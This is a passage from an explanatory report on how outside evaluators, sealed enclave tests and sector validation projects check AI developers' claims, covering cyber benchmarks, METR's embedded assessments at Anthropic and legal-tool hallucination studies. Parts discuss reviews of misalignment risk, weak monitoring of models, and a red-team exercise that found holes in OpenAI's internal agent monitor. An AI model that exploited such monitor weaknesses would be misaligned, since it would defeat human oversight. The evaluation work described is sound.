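The difference between versions also explains part of the public argument. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's partners received the stronger version, while some of the published tests used the weaker one. People who said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were often right about the version in those tests. The reverse happened with o3, whose product version was weaker than the one in the headlines.

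AISI's networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model would probably have succeeded more often if AISI had allowed it more than 100 million tokens.

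#### What partners and patches have shown

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The gap between the two models was especially clear on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of success on 16 to 18 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two. This result supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation better than the Firefox figure does, because it covers many flaws and both companies' models.

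The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Twenty-one organisations that Epoch AI tracked reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April, more than in the previous 15 months, and attributed 271 of them to Mythos Preview. Outsiders can count the patches but have to trust Mozilla about which tool found each flaw. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was also using OpenAI's models and did not say how much each model contributed.

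Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools, and called the release "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But curl is small, and experts and other AI scanners had already searched it thoroughly. The earlier scanners had found a dozen or more flaws, some of which were probably easier to find.

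The rise in reported flaws could come from a better model or from more searching. Project Glasswing's credits paid for an enormous amount of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security researcher LiveOverflow found that small models could match large ones at finding unknown flaws if he ran them several times, though he did not measure false alarms. To settle this, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious, which would still save security teams a lot of work.

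Other models have since overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have seen the old flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version from flaws that became known between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. The original benchmark gives credit for partial success and the new one apparently counts only complete success, so the drops in score don't measure contamination alone. Still, the 39.0% is a better guide than the 100% to how Astra would do against newly discovered flaws.

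Outsiders have confirmed Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws. They have also confirmed that it is very good at finding flaws, but not that it was much better at this than earlier models on an equal budget. XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview, still judged that GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses because it was much cheaper to run.

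### A broken signature scheme

Mythos Preview also produced a result that experts could judge without using the model. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum attacks. It had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, Anthropic described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength.

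Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 quintillion. An attack of 2^64 steps still takes a lot of computation, but the scheme no longer offers the security its designers promised.

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Few outside checks are this convincing, because the designers knew the scheme better than anyone and had every reason to look for a mistake in Anthropic's argument. They could check the attack from its description, without having access to Mythos Preview or trusting Anthropic.

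Anthropic also reported that the model had worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The withdrawal does not confirm any of this, or show how much the researcher contributed or how many other schemes the model might have examined without finding anything.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof requires even less trust, whether a person or a model wrote it, because a proof checker such as Lean, rather than a group of experts, confirms each step. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that the proof adds no axioms of its own, but this usually takes far less work than checking the whole argument.

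In autumn 2026, AI companies settled several famous problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. The theorem implies that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function of a matrix. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

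The following week Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem by showing that not every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of that space in place. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the counterexample. It also reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers, so anyone can be sure of the theorem even though outsiders had no way to test the model.

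These results show that AI systems can do mathematics of this difficulty at least sometimes, but a buyer can't learn from them how often. If a system can solve one open problem in a hundred and a company runs it on 300, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A system that solves half of all open problems would also be almost certain to produce a success, so if each company published only one proof, readers could not tell the two systems apart.

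As with the Fermat proof, the files don't show how much time was spent or how much humans helped. Companies can publish more than the proof, but they decide how much. OpenAI released an abridged version of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and some verification materials with two new results about the gaps between prime numbers. One result shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best figure of 240. The reasoning gives some idea of how the model reached the proofs, but because it covers only successful work, it can't show how many other problems the model failed to solve.

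Counting failures requires a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced such a benchmark in September. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Lean can check every solution, so scoring does not require trusting the developer. Every system gets the same problems and a limited budget, and each problem it fails to solve lowers its score.

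## Evaluators admitted by the developers, and sealed tests

Outsiders can confirm a theorem with a proof checker, but they can check how well an unreleased model works, or how much it speeds up the developer's own research, only if the developer gives them access. An admitted evaluator may see evidence that nobody could get from a public model. But the developer usually chooses the evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see and keeps some control over what the evaluator publishes.

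### The terms of admission

A contracted evaluator does a particular job, such as testing a model before release or reviewing a safety report. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or longer. METR has done both kinds of work. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR worked on with the developers. The three it did alone all covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are mostly public.

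METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free tokens. It raises money elsewhere, and in August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Anthropic therefore has no fee to withhold if it dislikes a finding, but it can still end METR's access.

The developer's control over publication varies a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only an internal report that Anthropic provided. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied far more internal evidence and could redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

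A newer agreement gives Anthropic less control. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has employee-like access and will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto the assessments, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

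| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20, 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto, and redaction of any part | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 5, 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of anything non-public | Most of the most informative evidence |
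| Embedded team, announced October 15, 2026 | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff use them | Redaction in narrow categories, no veto | No assessments yet under these terms |

Redactions had mattered less in earlier work. METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risks were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

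### Two reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about using the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field.

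In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues guessed that this was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic showed them but left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

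### The acceleration assessment

The public version of the August report also stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have informed readers better than "less than 2".

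METR studied the matter from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or a little over half a year of one person's work. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

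Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
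| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, such as those about how task difficulty is distributed, gave the wider range, and most fitted the data about equally well. At those rates, Anthropic's models would make as much progress in a year as they previously made in 13 to 35 months. The figure is lower when all developers are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

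METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the speed has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even people with full access can easily mistake their own speed for the company's. Brinsa points out that a researcher who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

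In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

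Anthropic's public figure was thus lower than the outside estimate, as the theory of incentives predicts for an ability with a safety threshold. This is weak support for the theory, because "not yet 2" and "about 2" differ by less than either side's uncertainty. Anthropic also had a reason to choose a high figure, since investors may like to hear that AI speeds up its research.

### What readers can infer from a redacted report

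According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions because confidential details might help its rivals speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the items withheld.

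METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted evidence, so Anthropic couldn't hide an unwelcome conclusion by removing the evidence for it. The public can also examine the benchmark index, which is fairly good evidence of faster progress but weaker evidence of a doubling. For the rest, readers have to rely on METR's judgement, in its words, "much more than would be ideal".

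Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the case for acceleration is stronger than METR is allowed to publish. That is possible, because the facts most useful to rivals might also be the best evidence of acceleration. But METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. So the redactions alone are no reason to expect a figure higher than METR's estimate.

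METR also depended on Anthropic for the records and interviews, and might not have noticed if something important was missing. It had acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game a review. During the 2026 assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR disclosed this, and also that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

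### The offers of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

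By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

More than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, responded to the offers by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). This open letter welcomes the idea but sets conditions for it to be credible:

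- Evaluators keep full editorial control. The developer may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can talk to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to redact, and may do so only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
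- Companies do not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

On paper, Anthropic's October agreement with METR goes a long way towards meeting these conditions, since METR takes no payment, has broad access and faces no veto. The November redactions are harder to judge. Information that could speed up rivals may well count as intellectual property, but the letter's signatories want evidence made public as well as findings. Accenture meets the first condition only if it does no other significant business with Anthropic. Some signatories would gain if more evaluators were embedded, including the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis and a member of METR's policy staff.

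### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors don't need the bank's invitation.

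Gyges wrote this before METR criticised Anthropic's evidence, monitoring and public wording in reviews published in October and November. The ties evidently do not keep METR from criticising Anthropic, though they could still soften its judgement in ways readers would not notice. The objections about staff and authority are stronger. Six people can do more than two and a half, but they still have to monitor a whole company. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

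Good access may also fail to produce good evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. Besides access, an evaluator needs a test that could contradict the developer's claim, and has to describe it well enough for someone else to repeat it. Even with its unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not produce a robust estimate of the model's time horizon. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat most of METR's November assessment, because only Anthropic has the data.

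Evaluators who rely on interviews also need staff to speak freely. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says that the three broke its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak considered communicating with METR part of the job and says that OpenAI objected to how it was done. The public evidence doesn't establish who is right, but staff who hear of the case may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

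### What companies do with the findings

An outside evaluation puts more pressure on a developer if bad results have consequences. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies and governments had acted on such results. They collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

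| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86.0%) |
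| Of the 211, findings with documented policy uptake | 40 (19.0%) |
| Cases of policy uptake that involved binding action | 1 |

A company was counted as responding only if it publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. This demanding standard excludes companies that fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. Other companies may have solved the problem in their next model or withdrawn the old one.

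The 86.0% is therefore the share of findings with no public record of action, and companies may have ignored fewer. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, for example, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings (57%), instead of the 25 (14%) in the public record. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, and users can't tell which of the reported hazards still exist.

In a three-week exercise, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

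The study is about risks, so it can't show how often developers exaggerate. An adverse finding may even mean that a model is more capable than its developer announced, for example if it can help with an attack that the developer thought it couldn't. But the study is relevant to whether reputation keeps developers honest. If a company can avoid publicly answering a serious safety finding, it can probably do the same when an outsider disputes a benchmark score. Casper and his colleagues recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, inspired by the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and finance. Casper also signed the open letter on embedded evaluators.

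### How a sealed test works

With an embedded evaluator, the developer keeps its secrets and the public has to trust a few people. Sealed tests use technical means to reduce this need for trust, at least for questions that can be answered with a benchmark.

In an ordinary test of a closed model, either the evaluator or the developer takes a risk. If the evaluator sends questions through the developer's API, the developer could keep them and train on them. The developer can promise not to log the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check that it keeps the promise. If the developer hands over the weights instead, the evaluator could leak them.

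Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a Google DeepMind pilot that avoids both risks. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the questions. Tests of this kind work roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the test, and each approves it.
2. A cloud computer opens an enclave, a protected area of memory that the processor keeps encrypted. Even the operator of the computer should not be able to read it.
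3. The hardware produces a signed statement of which program is running in the enclave. Each side checks the statement before it hands anything over.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only the results that both sides agreed to release come out.

The pilot used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, to manage the approvals and run the code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute for AI evaluation, tested it first with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. Anthropic and the UK AI Security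 Institute had rehearsed a similar test in 2024, but they used only public questions and GPT-2, an old public model, so neither side risked exposing confidential material.

The pilot mainly found that the method works when both sides have real secrets to protect. Isaac and colleagues give no scores in their announcement and refer readers to a technical report for details. The pilot is therefore evidence that sealed tests are feasible, but little evidence of whether Google's published scores are accurate. Flash-Lite is a small model from an earlier generation, so Google risked less than it would have with its best model.

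Sealed tests still require some trust. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators depended on the enclave to keep Google out of its own computers. Security researchers have broken some enclaves. The signed statement can help prove which program and model file ran, but someone also has to confirm that customers get the same model. The product may add a system prompt, filters and search, which a test of the bare model leaves out.

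A sealed test also can't show what the developer did beforehand. Sealing keeps the questions out of future training data, but the developer may already have trained on similar ones. If the developer arranges sealed tests of 20 versions and announces only the best score, that score will be too high, as it would be with any other test. The evaluator can prevent this by agreeing in advance to publish every result.

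Sealed tests could still settle some disputes over access, such as the one between Anthropic and the ARC Prize Foundation over prompt retention. If the test had run in an enclave, Anthropic would never have received the foundation's questions. Anthropic would also have been unable to monitor for misuse during the test, but that seems a small risk with a known tester and abstract puzzles.

### Secret questions and public trust

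Sealing a test hides the questions from readers as well as from the developer. If the FrontierMath problems had all been public, any mathematician could have reported the errors that Epoch AI later found, but developers could also have trained on the answers.

| Type of question | Can the developer train on it before the test? | Can readers check its quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes |
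| Private, sent through the programming interface | Yes, if it kept the question from an earlier test | No |
| Private, in a sealed test | No, if the enclave is secure and nobody leaked the question | No |
| Newly written, published after the test | No, if nobody leaked the question | Yes, but only afterwards |

It also matters who can see a private benchmark. FrontierMath was mostly hidden from the public but not from OpenAI. To judge a result on a private benchmark, readers need to know who wrote the benchmark, who paid for it and which developers have seen it.

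Test owners can give readers some evidence without publishing everything. Suppose an owner publishes 50 of its 500 private questions, chosen at random so that it can't pick the best ones. If experts find that five of the 50 are faulty, then about 10% of the whole set is probably faulty, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 18%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to reveal a problem as large as the one in FrontierMath.

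The owner can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set of questions before the test, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. When the owner later retires the set and releases it, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that these were the original questions. Readers can then check the whole test, though perhaps a year or two after they needed the score. The owner also has to write a new set each time it retires one, which is expensive when only experts can write the questions.

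## Validation projects run with law firms, hospitals, banks and regulators

Law firms, hospitals and banks employ experts who can write good test questions, and they want to know whether a product works before they rely on it. In some validation projects, sectoral stakeholders (a field's professionals, buyers and regulators, and the people it affects) help testers design the test, grade the answers or get access to the product.

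### A hospital tests a sepsis alarm

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early. This is the best-known precedent, although the model was not a language model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

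*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alarm setting studied, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis.

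The hospital had several advantages over an ordinary benchmark company. It had real cases, including the gaps and oddities in their records. Its doctors could say what counts as success, since a warning is of little use after they have started treatment. Its records also showed what the doctors did, which provided a human baseline. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom the doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

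Hospital staff also know the consequences of each kind of error. A missed case can kill a patient. A false alarm wastes only a few minutes, but after thousands of them nurses learn to ignore the real alarms. A hospital can't tell from an AUC whether to accept that trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Finally, the hospital was a customer already running the model on its records, so the researchers did not have to persuade Epic to give them access.

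Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it. A buyer who had read only Epic's figures would have expected much better performance than this hospital got, though one hospital's results may not apply to others. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had reworked the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first.

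### Legal research tools that were "hallucination-free"

Lawyers need sources for what they tell a court, but language models sometimes invent sources, an error called hallucination. Around 2023, the main suppliers of legal databases began selling research tools that search for relevant documents and give them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

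Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis published evidence for these claims. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, tested two Thomson Reuters products, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and, for comparison, GPT-4.

According to the 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?*, Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which it sold only to law firms at the time. The researchers instead tested the company's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a smaller library of articles by its legal editors. Thomson Reuters gave them access to the Westlaw tool only after the first results had appeared. LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated queries, so the researchers pasted their questions into a chat window by hand.

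The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick only those that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned points on which courts disagree or the law has changed, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement about the law or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A fourth person, who graded a sample of 48 answers using only the written rules, agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of them.

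| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was low because it did not fully answer many of the questions. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate and 6.5 for Westlaw's, so the difference between them is very unlikely to be due to chance.

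Some of the difference comes from the length of the answers. Westlaw's averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If every hundred words carried the same risk of a false statement, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its failure rate from 17% to about 26%, which would account for roughly half of the gap.

Many of the errors were hard to spot because the cited cases existed. In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which is impossible on a question of federal law. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case by someone else. Because the case was real, the answer kept LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" promise in a narrow sense, but not in the ordinary sense a lawyer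 might have relied on.

How much such errors matter depends on how long it takes to find them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lawyer needs an hour to answer a question without help, and has to start again whenever the tool is wrong. If the tool is wrong a third of the time and checking an answer takes 20 minutes, the lawyer spends an average of 40 minutes per question and saves 20. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average is 65 minutes, five more than without the tool.

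#### What the vendors replied

Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, saying in a statement carried by infoDOCKET that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into primary law and would understandably do badly at it. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticized the researchers for quoting a Thomson Reuters executive as saying that document search cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that he was talking about the Westlaw tool, which they had not tested. The criticism was fair, although the company had caused the problem by refusing access. When the team did test the Westlaw tool, it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

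Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The researchers had measured 42%. Leaving out incomplete answers raises their figure only to 56%, so most of the disagreement must come from the choice of questions or the standard for a correct answer.

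Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose, and they say their results do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. But only the vendors know what customers ask, so nobody else can check the 90% figure. Thomson Reuters could make it checkable by having an outside panel grade the answers to a random sample of real questions, with client details removed.

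LexisNexis said its own analysis suggested a much lower rate of hallucination than the Stanford study had found, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). It also used the study as advertising, telling customers in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as its rival, Ask Practical Law AI. It added that it had promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. By then it had released a new version, which the study did not cover.

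### The Vals legal reports

The Stanford team did the testing with little help from the vendors. Vals AI, which later scored Claude Fable 5 with and without its fallback, tried to get vendors and law firms to cooperate. Firms had been duplicating one another's work by checking every new product themselves, according to *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* by Legaltech Hub, a partner in the project.

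The first report, in February 2025, covered Harvey Assistant, Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, Vecflow's Oliver and vLex's Vincent AI. The seven tasks included summarising documents, answering questions about them, and redlining (marking proposed changes to a contract). According to LegalTechTalk, the plan was for lawyers supplied by the company Cognia to do the same tasks, and for graders to score people and products under the same scheme. Harvey scored 94.8% on questions about documents. The lawyers scored 79.7% on redlining, beating the products.

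Vendors could withdraw from a single task or from the whole study before publication. LexisNexis withdrew, and told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade had made the analysis of its product out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). That may well be true, since these products change every few months, but a vendor with a bad score could give the same reason.

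The second report, published in October 2025, covered legal research, as the Stanford study had. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* lists Reed Smith, Fisher Phillips, McDermott Will & Emery, Ogletree Deakins, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss among the firms whose lawyers supplied the 200 questions. Graders assessed whether each answer was accurate, supported by citations and easy to understand, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Law firms and academics graded the answers blind, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

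Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On 200 questions, chance can easily move a score by 3 points, so the order of the four products means little. Their lead over the lawyers is more interesting because all four were ahead. But the comparison depends on the lawyers' expertise and how much time they had, since a specialist with a full day would presumably have done better than a generalist in a hurry. The products struggled with questions that involved several jurisdictions.

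The largest suppliers are missing from these results. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) mentions a major vendor that took part but did not want its results made public. The October report is therefore good evidence that some legal research tools could beat a group of lawyers in July 2025, when Vals AI ran the tests, but it provides no evidence about the products most American lawyers already had.

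#### What withdrawal does to an average

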